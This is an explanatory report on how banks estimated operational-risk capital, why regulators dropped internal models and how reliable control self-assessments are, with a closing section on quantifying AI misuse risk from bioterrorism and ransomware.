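The severity distribution could change the result by much more than any plausible adjustment for controls. The single-loss approximation shows why. If very large losses are common enough, a disastrous year nearly always results from one enormous loss rather than unusually many moderate ones. The chance that the year's total exceeds some very high amount is then roughly the expected number of losses multiplied by the chance that a single loss exceeds that amount.

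Suppose a bank expects ten losses above €1 million a year, which is realistic given that 41 banks in the 2008 exercise averaged about 24. To find the amount that its total losses for the year have a 0.1% chance of exceeding, the bank needs the amount that only one in 10,000 of its losses above €1 million would exceed. Each loss has a 0.01% chance of exceeding that amount, and 10 × 0.01% = 0.1%.

The size of that loss depends on the tail of the distribution. A common choice is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds an amount *x* is:

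chance = (*x* / €1 million)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how heavy the tail is. A loss that is ten times as rare is 10^ξ times as large, so it is five times as large if ξ is 0.7 and ten times as large if ξ is 1. Setting the chance to 1 in 10,000 and solving for *x* gives:

capital ≈ €1 million × 10,000^ξ

This is a special case of the formula that Böcker and Klüppelberg derived. They compared the formula with simulations and found that it works best when the tail is very heavy.

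| ξ | Average loss above €1 million | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | €2.5 million | €0.25 billion |
| 0.7 | €3.3 million | €0.63 billion |
| 0.8 | €5 million | €1.6 billion |
| 0.9 | €10 million | €4.0 billion |
| 1.0 | infinite | €10 billion |

Each increase of 0.1 in ξ multiplies the capital by about 2.5. An infinite average means that the average of the recorded losses never settles, because eventually a new loss is large enough to raise it again. No bank can lose an infinite amount, so the curve must become inaccurate above some loss size, but the recorded losses don't show what that size is.

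Such values are plausible. Böcker and Klüppelberg cite Moscadelli's estimates, which range from about 0.6 to 1.5 and are based on losses that the Basel Committee collected. At 1.5, the formula gives €1 trillion, which is more capital than any bank has.

Suppose the bank with ξ = 0.8 improves its controls so much that it expects five large losses a year instead of ten. The capital it needs falls from €1.6 billion to €0.9 billion, a reduction of 43%. But if the true value of ξ is 0.9, the bank needs €2.1 billion even with the better controls, so an error of 0.1 in ξ outweighs the benefit of halving the number of losses.

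A single bank has too few large losses to estimate ξ precisely. Five years of data would give this bank about 50 losses above €1 million. Even if these losses followed a Pareto distribution exactly, the standard error of the estimate would be ξ divided by the square root of 50, or 0.11 when ξ is 0.8. Values of ξ within one standard error of 0.8 give capital figures from €0.56 billion to €4.5 billion, and a range this wide would contain the true figure only about two-thirds of the time.

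Pooling losses across banks helps, but not enough. The 41 banks recorded 3,005 losses of €1 million or more over three years, according to figures the Basel Committee published in 2010. Of these, 662 (22%) were €5 million or more. A Pareto tail with ξ = 0.7 would put 10% of them above that level, and one with ξ = 1 would put 20% there, so the pooled data look more like the heavier tail. This check is rough because it mixes banks of very different sizes. The pooled data are also little help in estimating the loss the bank needs to know about. On average, only 0.3 of 3,005 losses would be as large as the one-in-10,000 loss, so most collections of that size would include none.

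Banks filled the gap with scenarios. Many had about 20 times as many scenarios above €10 million as recorded losses of that size. The experts seem to have imagined a much thinner tail than Moscadelli found. In the Basel Committee's data exercise, the typical bank's scenarios implied a loss above €88 million once in 100 years and one above €194 million once in 1,000 years. The rarer loss is only 2.2 times as large, which corresponds to a ξ of about 0.34. The comparison is loose because the two figures are medians across different banks, but a thinner tail fits a bias that the Committee described in its survey. People who start from a familiar figure tend to adjust it too little, and so understate extreme losses.

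Heavy tails can also make the rule of adding up the cells produce too little capital. For two independent cells like the one in the example, with ξ = 0.8, addition gives €3.2 billion, which is more cautious than the €2.8 billion from treating them as one pool of 20 losses a year. With ξ = 1.2, addition gives €126 billion, but the pool gives €145 billion.

### Millions of losses in one unit

Banks still had far more evidence than AI developers have. In the 2008 exercise, 119 banks submitted 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion, including 171,882 losses of €20,000 or more. The Basel Committee could also relate losses to the size of the business, and found that the typical bank had 0.82 losses of €20,000 or more per year for each billion euros of assets.

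Banks could learn from disasters at other banks as well as from their own experience. In 2001 the Basel Committee urged the industry to build shared databases with consistent definitions, and banks later pooled anonymised loss records through associations such as ORX. Data from other banks must be used with care, because a fraud at a large investment bank may be irrelevant to a small savings bank, and collections based on press reports contain too many spectacular cases.

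Banks had the least data on the largest losses, which mattered most. The 20 largest losses in the exercise made up 29.5% of the total amount, and the 41 AMA banks had fewer than 40 losses above €100 million between them. Frontier AI developers have no comparable pool of even moderate losses from misuse of their models, so they can't fit a severity distribution.

AI developers also lack a common unit for measuring harm. Money suited the banks because the aim was to keep each one solvent. The banks therefore counted whatever an event cost them, including legal settlements, but not harm to customers that they never had to compensate. If a developer's model helped someone close a hospital, the developer might lose nothing, and a record of its own losses would then leave out the harm to patients.

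## Why did regulators stop accepting banks' own operational-risk models?

The Basel Committee said it was withdrawing the AMA mainly because the approach was too complex, banks' results were not comparable, and people had lost confidence in the capital ratios that depended on those results. A more basic problem was that nobody could check a bank's estimate of a loss that should occur once in 1,000 years, and a bank with a lower estimate needed less capital.

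### From review to withdrawal

In October 2014, the Basel Committee set out to replace only the simple methods, which set capital as a percentage of gross income. It had noticed that these requirements stayed level or fell during and after the financial crisis, while operational losses became more frequent and severe. Under such a rule, a bank that earns less in a crisis needs less capital, even if frauds and lawsuits increase. The Committee therefore proposed using a new measure of a bank's size and activity, called the business indicator, instead of gross income. According to the law firm Shearman & Sterling (2016), it was reviewing the AMA at the same time.

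In March 2016, the Basel Committee concluded in *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* that the AMA's "inherent complexity" and the wide range of modelling practices had made banks' risk-weighted assets more variable. These assets are the denominator of a bank's capital ratio. Banks multiply their operational-risk capital requirement by 12.5 and add the result to them. If two equally risky banks calculate requirements of €1 billion and €2 billion, the second reports €12.5 billion more in risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio looks worse.

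In a press release on the same day, the Basel Committee (2016) added that the AMA had left some banks with too little capital. It proposed to replace both the AMA and the simple methods with a single formula. Stefan Ingves, the Committee's chairman, expected the change to have a "relatively neutral" effect on capital at most banks, so the main aim was not to raise requirements.

The Basel Committee published the final standard in December 2017. *Basel III* (2017) says that many people "lost faith" in banks' risk-weighted capital ratios at the height of the financial crisis. Those ratios cover every kind of risk, so the remark is not specific evidence against operational-risk models. The Committee kept internal models for credit risk but limited how far they could reduce a bank's capital requirement. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2017), a bank's risk-weighted assets could not fall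 below 72.5% of the figure from the standardised methods. But the Committee removed operational-risk models from the minimum requirement altogether. The new standard took effect on 1 January 2023, after the Committee postponed it by a year in March 2020.

### A thousand years of records

The bank in the earlier Pareto example had ten losses above €1 million a year, and its capital depended on the loss size that only one in 10,000 of them would exceed. The AMA required five years of data, but the bank would need about 10,000 such losses, or 1,000 years of its own records, to find that size without extrapolating.

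A bigger bank records losses faster, but it also has to estimate a rarer loss. With 100 losses a year, it has to estimate the size that only one loss in 100,000 would exceed, and recording 100,000 losses would still take 1,000 years. A hundred banks could pool ten years of records each to get 1,000 years' worth, but the result would describe an individual bank only if the banks were alike and their business had not changed.

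Cope, Mignola and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, examined whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the internal and external data they had. They found many of the problems "insurmountable" and suggested changing the regulation instead. This criticism came from inside the industry, as Mignola was head of operational risk at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and chaired the data association ORX. Central Banking's *Basel's '99.9% standard' for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief* reports that he told a London conference that one or a few very large losses tend to dominate the data.

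Because the records are too short, the bank has to extrapolate, and the result depends on the shape of the tail. *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) drew attention to fitted distributions whose average loss is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives a simple example, in which you divide 1 by a number picked at random between 0 and 1. The answer follows the Pareto distribution with ξ = 1. It is above 10 one time in ten and above 100 one time in 100, and its average is infinite.

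Real losses can have even heavier tails. Giacometti, Rachev and colleagues, in *Heavy-tailed distributional model for operational losses*, studied a large European bank and reported results in line with other studies that had found ξ above 1. A bank with such a fit could report an absurdly large capital figure or choose a distribution with a thinner tail, and it had little basis in its data for deciding between them.

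### Equal risks, unequal capital

The shortage of data would have caused large differences between banks' capital figures even without the differences in modelling practice that the Committee blamed for the lack of comparability. Suppose two banks are identical to the one in the example, with a true ξ of 0.8, and both use the same correct method on five years of data. They will have suffered different large losses by chance, so their estimates of ξ will differ. In about half of such pairs, one bank's capital figure would be at least 2.7 times the other's. A supervisor could not tell from the two figures that the banks were equally risky.

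Methods also differed. Mitic notes that several severity distributions usually fit the same losses and that the resulting capital figures "can differ widely". Banks very often chose a figure close to those of previous years. This made a bank's capital look stable, but the stability was not evidence that the model was right, because it came from the bank's choice of figure.

A single new loss could also more than double the capital a bank needed. Suppose the example bank has 50 losses in its data and an estimated ξ of 0.8, so it needs €1.6 billion of capital. It then suffers a loss of €200 million, which should happen about once in 75 years according to its own model. With this loss added, the standard estimate of ξ rises to 0.89 and the capital to €3.6 billion. The increase is ten times the loss, and most of it disappears when the loss becomes too old to count.

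*Bank capital for operational risk*, which concentrates on the American rules, also describes how small changes in the data dramatically change the modelled figure. It suggests that regulators fix, or "anchor", the key parameters and let each bank scale the result to its own data. In the example, if the regulator fixed ξ at 0.8 for every bank, the €200 million loss would count only as one more loss, and capital would rise by less than 2%. But the regulator's choice of ξ would determine most of the result, and the regulator has no reliable way to estimate ξ either.

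### When a low estimate saves money

These errors are more worrying because a bank gains from a low estimate, which lets it use less capital from shareholders, usually a more expensive source of funding than borrowing. The best evidence on whether this incentive affects banks' models comes from credit risk, a different type of risk with far better data. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies what happened when Germany began letting banks use their own credit-risk models in 2007.

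Under the new rules, a bank with an approved model estimated the chance that each borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital the bank had to hold. Of the 1,603 German banks in the sample, 45 applied to use models. These banks were large and made about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, over up to five years. During the transition, a bank's estimates therefore affected its capital requirement for some loans but not others.

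Behn and colleagues used this to compare estimates for the same company in the same year. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two of the 45 banks, and only one of the loans is in a portfolio that has already moved to the new rules. Both banks are estimating the manufacturer's chance of default, so their estimates should be similar on average. But the estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

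The lower estimates were also wrong. If the banks had used actual default rates, their requirement for the modelled loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher. The banks' estimates for loans still under the old rules did not have this bias. The banks charged similar or higher interest rates on the modelled loans, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. The bias was larger at banks that were short of capital, and under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

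When an existing loan moved to the new rules, the bank's estimate for it did not change significantly. The problem was worst in new lending. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about fraud and compare the result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. They acknowledge that other interpretations are possible, but think the most natural one is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements. The estimates fell short even though supervisors had examined every model and banks had to validate their models every year.

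Nobody has shown the same bias in the AMA, and it would be hard to show. The study compared the estimates with defaults at a large number of companies, but a bank's 99.9% loss figure can't be checked that way. If the figure is right, the bank has a 98% chance of getting through 20 years without exceeding it. If the true yearly chance of exceeding it is five times as high, the bank still has a 90% chance of doing so. Supervisors were therefore less likely to notice bias in the AMA, and banks had a similar motive to introduce it. The AMA also gave banks more freedom than the credit-risk rules did, especially over scenarios and control ratings.

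The incentive was probably not the only reason, since the Committee kept credit-risk models despite it. With operational-risk models, banks had the same incentive and nobody could check their estimates. AI developers who rate their own models' catastrophic risks are in much the same position.

### A formula without control ratings

The Basel Committee's current standard replaces the estimate of a 1-in-1,000-year loss with a calculation that starts from a bank's business indicator. The indicator combines income and expenses from lending, services and trading, averaged over three years. Trading results count by size, whether they are profits or losses, so a €2 billion trading loss raises the indicator as much as a €2 billion profit. Under the old rules, such a loss would have reduced gross income and therefore the capital requirement.

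The bank then takes 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. The percentages rise because the Committee found in 2014 that operational risk grows faster than a bank's size. The result is called the business indicator component. For a bank with an indicator of €10 billion, it is €0.12 billion + €1.35 billion = €1.47 billion.

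Finally, the bank multiplies this component by a factor that depends on its losses over the past ten years:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average annual losses / component)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If the bank lost €200 million a year on average, 15 times that is €3 billion, about twice the component. The multiplier is then 1.25, and the bank needs about €1.84 billion of capital.

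| Average annual losses | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.54 | €0.80 billion |
| €98 million | 1.00 | €1.47 billion |
| €200 million | 1.25 | €1.84 billion |
| €400 million | 1.57 | €2.31 billion |

The logarithm dampens the effect of losses, so doubling them from €200 million to €400 million a year raises the requirement by only 26%. A new loss of €200 million adds €20 million to the ten-year average and about €60 million to required capital. In the Pareto example, for a different bank, a loss of that size added €2 billion.

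The calculation does not use scenarios or ratings of controls. If a bank improves its controls, its capital requirement falls only if its losses fall, and then only gradually. Suppose new controls immediately halve this bank's losses to €100 million a year. After one year, a tenth of the loss record reflects the improvement, and the requirement has fallen by €30 million. After ten years, it has fallen by about €360 million. Under the AMA, a bank whose managers rated its fraud controls "strong" could have changed its scenarios, and so its capital requirement, before the controls had prevented any losses.

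### What critics of the formula found

Critics raised serious objections to the formula, but they tested the March 2016 draft, which the Committee later changed. The draft counted losses above €10 million twice as heavily as smaller ones, and losses above €100 million more heavily still. In *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) simulated 1,000 years of losses at banks whose true risk never changed, and found that the capital required by the draft could more than double from one year to the next.

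One assumption in this test put the formula at a disadvantage. All the simulated banks had a business indicator of €2 billion, but the largest lost at least €769 million a year on average, which is implausibly high for a bank of that size. Peters and colleagues also tried an indicator of €14.7 billion, chosen so that the formula and a standard loss model gave the same long-run capital of €1.87 billion. Even then, the formula gave about twice its long-run average in some years.

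The final version is steadier because it gives no extra weight to large losses. Suppose the bank with an indicator of €10 billion and losses of €200 million a year had only small losses until it suffered a single loss of €1 billion. Its capital would rise by 14% under the final formula, compared with 36% under the draft.

The complaint that the formula is insensitive to risk applies to both versions. In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach for Operational Risk*, Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) compared banks of similar size, some with the mildest patterns of loss and others with the most dangerous. The draft formula required at most 50% more capital from the second group than from the first, while a model would have required over 30 times as much. In some cases the draft's capital would have covered all but the worst year in 100, and in others all but the worst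 in a million. The three had themselves called many of the problems with measuring operational risk insurmountable in 2009, but a model that is often wrong by a factor of three can still tell apart two banks whose risks differ by a factor of 30, which the formula barely does.

Mignola and colleagues, who worked for Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, also found that the draft's results varied more than those of a simple internal model. They based the banks' sizes on a survey of 54 banks by ORX (2016). The finding is weaker because they generated the losses from a lognormal distribution, a common choice for severity, and then fitted the same type of distribution to them, so the model always had the right shape of tail. Real banks did not know the right shape, and their different guesses about it were one of the Committee's main complaints.

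Peters and colleagues also predicted that the formula would change banks' behaviour for the worse. If better risk management does not immediately reduce a bank's capital requirement, the bank may take more risk to pay for the capital it has to hold anyway. If recorded losses raise the requirement, staff have a reason to overlook losses, split them up or misclassify them. The formula also uses only past losses, so a new threat has no effect on the requirement until it has caused losses. These are reasonable concerns, but the first two are predictions rather than observations, and the AMA also gave banks reasons to record fewer losses.

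They preferred to keep internal models and standardise them. *Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2025) repeats the main objections in nearly the same words and makes the same recommendation. Standardising would have removed the differences that came from banks' choices of method, but the two identical banks' capital would still have differed by chance unless regulators had also fixed the shape of the tail.

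### Where the rules stand

The Basel standard lets national supervisors remove most of the formula's remaining instability by setting the multiplier to 1 for every bank, but this makes the formula even less sensitive to risk. The bank in the example then needs €1.47 billion of capital whether it loses €20 million or €400 million a year, and it can no longer lower that requirement by hiding losses. According to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, Australia adopted the standard in January 2023 without using banks' loss history, and Canada adopted it a month later with loss history included.

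The European Union has applied its version since January 2025, and British regulators set 1 January 2027 as their start date. Both left past losses out of the calculation. The United States, which had required its largest banks to use the AMA, moved more slowly. In July 2023 its regulators proposed a version in which past losses could raise a bank's requirement but not lower it. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, announced plans to drop that adjustment from the proposal.

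Even a simple formula needs some interpretation. In March 2026 the Basel Committee clarified how banks should count rental income from investment properties in the business indicator, according to A&O Shearman's *BCBS finalises technical amendment to Basel framework* (2026). But an outsider with the accounts can settle a question like that, and could never settle which of two severity distributions a bank should use.

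Banks still model operational risk. The formula sets only the minimum capital requirement, and supervisors can require more after reviewing each bank individually. For these reviews, banks assess their own capital needs, often with the same kinds of loss models and scenarios they used under the AMA. Supervisors can question the assumptions and reach a different view, and a low estimate cannot take a bank's requirement below the minimum.

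## How reliable are organisations' ratings of their own controls?

Control ratings no longer affect a bank's minimum capital, but banks still use them to decide which controls to repair. Banks usually produce these ratings through a risk and control self-assessment (RCSA), in which the people who run an activity rate its risks and controls. Evidence from American companies' accounts suggests that when an organisation's own management rates its controls as good, outsiders learn very little about whether the controls work.

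### From a list of risks to a rating

In an example with invented ratings, the managers of a trading desk first list what could go wrong, including a trader taking large unauthorised positions and hiding them. They estimate how likely this would be, and how much it could cost, if the desk had no controls. They rate this inherent risk "high".

They then list the controls on that risk. For example, back-office staff might ask the other party to each trade to confirm it, which would expose any trade that the trader had made up. The managers rate the design of each control and how well it operates, and combine these ratings into one for the whole set. Finally, they look up the residual risk in a grid such as this one:

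| Inherent risk | Strong controls | Adequate controls | Weak controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Medium | High |
| Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Low | Low | Low | Low |

If the managers rate the controls "strong", the risk of hidden trading falls from high to low and probably nobody does anything more about it. If they rate them "weak", the risk stays high and somebody has to produce a plan. The residual rating of a risk that starts high therefore depends entirely on the managers' opinion of their own controls. The grid also has the same problems as subtracting ordinal scores.

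### A good control that isn't running

A control's design effectiveness is how well it would work if staff ran it as intended. Its operating effectiveness is how well it works in practice, which depends on whether staff always run it properly and on everything it should cover. A manager can judge design effectiveness by reading a description of the control, but judging operating effectiveness requires checking what staff did over several months.

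Suppose that asking for confirmation would expose 95% of fictitious trades, but staff ask for it on only 70% of trades. The control then exposes 66.5% of fictitious trades (95% × 70%) and misses 33.5%, nearly seven times the 5% it would miss if staff always asked. A trader who knows which trades staff don't check can get all the fictitious ones through. An AI company's controls can also fail to run when they should. At Anthropic, classifiers that should have been screening conversations turned out to be inactive.

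### What bank supervisors found

The Basel Committee's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014) covered 60 systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the wider financial system. Most had some form of self-assessment, but fewer than half used it throughout the bank. Some carried it out only when a business changed something, and some left out at least one of inherent risk, control ratings and residual risk. A "low" residual risk rating may therefore mean different things at different banks.

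Ratings tend to be too generous, partly because the managers who rate a control often run it or depend on it. They know it best, but rating it "weak" means criticising their own work, and they may miss the same flaws they missed when they set it up. The usual remedy is for a separate risk team to challenge the ratings. The Committee listed this as a "noteworthy" practice, which suggests that it was far from universal, and some banks had difficulty showing that any independent review had taken place.

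A poor rating also creates work. A manager who rates a control "weak" can expect a repair plan, a deadline and more attention from auditors. Rating it "adequate" avoids all of that unless something goes wrong, and the manager may have changed jobs by then.

Managers also rarely find out that their ratings were wrong. Only one bank told the Committee that it used its loss records to check whether staff had misjudged a risk or control. A simple check is whether processes with "strong" controls lose less money than similar processes with "weak" ones. If they don't, the ratings aren't useful. Near misses and unexplained profits can also reveal a broken control, but only a few banks collected and analysed information on all these events, including losses.

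Finally, a manager can't rate a control that doesn't exist. If nobody has ever built a check for trades at abnormal prices, the form won't list one, and every control it does list may still deserve a "strong" rating. Many banks also assessed only their business units and left out risk management, compliance and internal audit, although the business units' controls often rely on those departments. Only about two-thirds of the banks had fully introduced risk and control assessments for new products and initiatives.

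The Committee's review itself relied on self-assessment by banks, which answered 180 questions and rated their own practices from 1 to 4. Supervisors did not check the answers on site. Most banks said that they fully complied with the principle of "three lines of defence", under which business managers control their own risks, a separate risk team challenges them, and internal auditors check both. But the banks' written comments described much more varied practice, including risk teams without enough staff. The Committee still concluded that banks had made "insufficient progress", so their actual practices were probably worse than their answers implied. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021) updated the guidance on managing change, one of the areas where the review found banks furthest behind.

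### How often companies report weak controls

The Basel review does not show how often control ratings are wrong. The best figures come from American financial reporting. Under Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, management must evaluate the company's controls over financial reporting every year and disclose any material weakness, meaning a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or catch a significant error in its accounts in time. If the company later has to correct, or "restate", its accounts, researchers can check what management had said about the controls.

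Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, examined companies whose restatements they could link to control weaknesses that existed at the time of the original errors. All of these companies should have disclosed a weakness in their original control reports, but only 32.4% did. The rest reported that their controls were effective. The share that disclosed their weaknesses also fell over time.

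If that figure held for companies in general, a clean report would be weak evidence that controls are effective. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies have a material weakness and the other 900 correctly report effective controls. About 32 of the 100 would disclose their weakness, and 68 would report effective controls. Of the 968 companies with clean reports, 68 (7%) would have a weakness, so a clean report would lower the chance of a weakness only from 10% to 7%.

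Rice and Weber warn that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement, and excluding these could bias the results in either direction. The sample leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness and fixed it before it caused an error, which makes companies look less candid than they are. It also leaves out companies with weaknesses that nobody discovered, which has the opposite effect. Some weaknesses may also have been much easier to see after the restatement than before it.

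Incentives seem to be part of the reason some companies don't disclose weaknesses in their controls. Companies that needed to raise outside funding were less likely to disclose them, while those that had recently changed management were more likely to, perhaps because new managers have less reason to defend old controls.

The risk of penalties could also discourage managers from reporting weak controls. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 of them, or 20%, had reported material weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News (2015). The American Accounting Association reports that these companies were more likely to be penalised than the others. One explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it. The companies that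 disclosed weaknesses may also have had worse problems, which would account for some of the difference.

In most of Rice and Weber's cases, the outside auditor also failed to report the weakness. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examines 56 companies that amended their first reports under Section 404 because management and the auditor had both missed material weaknesses. It compares them with 344 companies that reported such weaknesses straight away. In both studies, these failures were more common at larger companies, at clients of the biggest audit firms, and at companies that paid their auditors relatively large fees for other work.

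These studies cannot show whether auditors are more accurate than managers, because they focus on cases where both failed. Rice and Weber did find more disclosure where auditors put in more effort. This is mildly encouraging, although auditors probably work harder at companies that already look troubled.

### UBS's controls at the end of 2010

The Swiss bank UBS had to evaluate its controls under the same American law because its shares traded in the United States. In March 2011, its auditor, Ernst & Young, gave the opinion that the bank's controls over financial reporting had been effective on 31 December 2010, according to UBS's annual report for 2010. In September 2011, the bank discovered that a trader in London had lost about $2.3 billion. The next month, UBS (2011) announced that its management had found the controls ineffective as of 31 December 2010.

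The trader had placed large bets on stock indices and hidden the risk behind fictitious trades that appeared to offset them. Two controls should have exposed the fictitious trades. The first required staff to ask the other party to confirm any trade due to settle more than 15 days later, but it was not operating. The second matched trades between the bank's own desks, and it was running but did not work properly.

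UBS's management also confirmed that the 2010 accounts were reliable, so the bank had nothing to restate. A study like Rice and Weber's would therefore have missed this failure.

UBS's operational-risk staff had looked for this kind of problem in 2008, after a trading scandal at the French bank Société Générale. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), in which Britain's financial regulator at the time fined UBS £29.7 million, reports that the staff found nothing a rogue trader could exploit systematically for a long period. But they found that reports on cancelled and amended trades were not picking out abnormal patterns, that supervisors lacked good information, and that support staff did not challenge traders enough. They also suggested a separate review of trading in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), the business in which the UBS trader worked.

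In December 2010, the operational-risk staff completed a follow-up and concluded that the bank had dealt with these weaknesses. A new computer system was sending alerts to supervisors, and training had encouraged support staff to ask questions. The operational-risk staff decided that the ETF review was unnecessary because internal auditors had recently covered that desk. Investigators later found that unauthorised trading and concealment had begun on a much smaller scale in December 2008, two years before the follow-up ended.

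The new system seemed to address the 2008 findings well, but it had serious gaps in operation. Its report on late and altered futures trades did not work until 26 August 2011, and then went only to the traders themselves. The equivalent report on ETF trades went to a manager who had stopped supervising the desk in April 2011. The December review could not have caught that mistake because the desk had not yet changed supervisors. A yearly rating can be out of date for months before the next review.

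Internal auditors had noticed in June 2010 that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed. They rated this a medium risk, which allowed them to close the issue based on the evidence they had received, without substantive testing of the fix. They were satisfied that the bank had resolved it.

UBS admitted in its *3Q11 Financial Report* (2011) that its systems had detected unauthorised or unexplained activity but that nobody had investigated it sufficiently. The trader's supervisor, the staff who matched trades and the staff who checked profits all had reason to ask questions in the summer of 2011, but they accepted the trader's explanations too readily. During August the trader asked the profit-checking staff to suspend $1.6 billion of entries, and they did not adequately challenge the requests.

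A self-assessment would probably have listed supervision, matching and profit checks as three controls. But all three relied on the word of the person they were supposed to check, so they had a common cause of failure. Rating each one separately would not have revealed this.

Switzerland's regulator, FINMA (2012), found that UBS had evaluated its operational risks largely through a yearly self-assessment by traders and internal controllers. It also found that the bank had failed to produce an important control report for several months without anybody noticing. UBS had started to improve the self-assessment in January 2011 but finished too late.

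UBS used a stricter standard after the loss. By the end of 2011, it had repaired the two controls, and management was satisfied that they were well designed and in operation. But according to its *Form 20-F*, UBS still rated its controls over financial reporting ineffective because staff had not tested the repairs for long enough to know that they worked. Staff had tested parts of the new arrangements every month from November 2011 to February 2012, and management wanted more testing before it changed the rating.

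### What self-assessment is good for

One good defence of self-assessment is that its main purpose is to find problems and make somebody responsible for fixing them, so it can be useful even if the scores are poor measurements. People who use a process every day know about shortcuts that an outsider might take months to discover. Writing down who is responsible for each control also helps prevent confusion like that at UBS, where line managers were unsure what they were supposed to monitor.

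The 2008 review at UBS supports this defence, although a central risk team carried it out rather than the desk. The team identified several of the weaknesses that mattered three years later and picked out the right business for a closer look. The damaging mistake was the later judgement that the bank had fixed these weaknesses.

An organisation should take a "weak" rating more seriously than a "strong" one, because managers have little to gain by inventing a weakness in their own controls but several reasons to overlook a real one. So a self-assessment can justify repairing a control without justifying a large reduction in the estimated risk.

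Using self-assessment scores to make important decisions can make the assessments worse at finding problems. If a "strong" rating reduces a bank's capital requirement or helps a manager get a new product approved, people have a reason to leave problems out. The Basel Committee found that some banks used their risk assessment tools mainly to calculate capital, while others had not fully introduced the tools because that calculation did not require them. Both groups were neglecting the best use of self-assessment, which is finding problems.

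## Can the risk of an AI system without safeguards be estimated?

Researchers can estimate the risk of a system without safeguards for some kinds of misuse, but only roughly. In the most careful published estimates, the top of the range is often about 100 times the bottom. The risk from misalignment is harder to estimate because there is no record of past catastrophes to start from.

These errors also affect the estimate of residual risk. If the 2% in the hospital example is wrong by a factor of 100, the residual risk estimate is too, however well the developer has measured its safeguards.

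### From a test result to a yearly risk

A capability test might show that a model helps beginners make a virus. To turn that result into a yearly probability of an epidemic, an assessor also has to estimate how many people would try, how often, how likely they would be to succeed with the model's help, and how much harm a success would do.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through this chain for "lone wolf" attacks, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. Righetti imagines a future AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts judges satisfactory.

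Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups. These are the estimates that change, or could change, with AI:

| Group | People | Could make the virus (before → with AI) | Would try each year, per million (before → with AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
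| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The calculation multiplies the numbers in each row, then adjusts for the chance that the authorities stop the attacker and the roughly 20% chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. AI doubles the risk from the PhDs. It multiplies the risk from the graduates by 22, because 11 times as many of them could make the virus and they would be twice as likely to try.

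Righetti estimates that the overall yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% before AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% with it (90% range 0.15% to 13%). Both estimates assume no further safeguards, so the 1.0% is an inherent risk.

A trial could measure the rise from 1% to 11%, but not the doubling in graduates' willingness to attack, which is a judgement about very rare people. Without that doubling, the risk from graduates would rise 11-fold instead of 22-fold. Six experts and five superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the work and gave similar estimates, with the probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement is some reassurance, although reading Righetti's figures may have influenced their estimates.

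The range is too wide to show whether the risk meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Righetti values the extra deaths at about $100 billion a year and says this would meet the definition. But the estimate of expected deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. At the same value per death, that is $10 billion to $2.5 trillion, which includes values above and below OpenAI's threshold.

### How SaferAI models a cyber attack

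SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a more elaborate version of this chain for cyber attacks in December 2025. Each of its models multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* combines types of attacker, target and method, which could produce 560 combinations. The researchers dropped unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, favoured attacks that were already common or that AI seemed likely to help with, and ended up with nine scenarios. These range from an amateur tricking a small company into paying an invoice to the wrong account, up to a leading state stealing missile designs.

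The best documented of the nine covers ransomware attacks by gangs of about ten professional criminals on companies with 75 to 250 employees. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates that there are ten such gangs. Without AI, each gang makes 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim about $815,000. Multiplying these figures gives losses of a little over $100 million a year.

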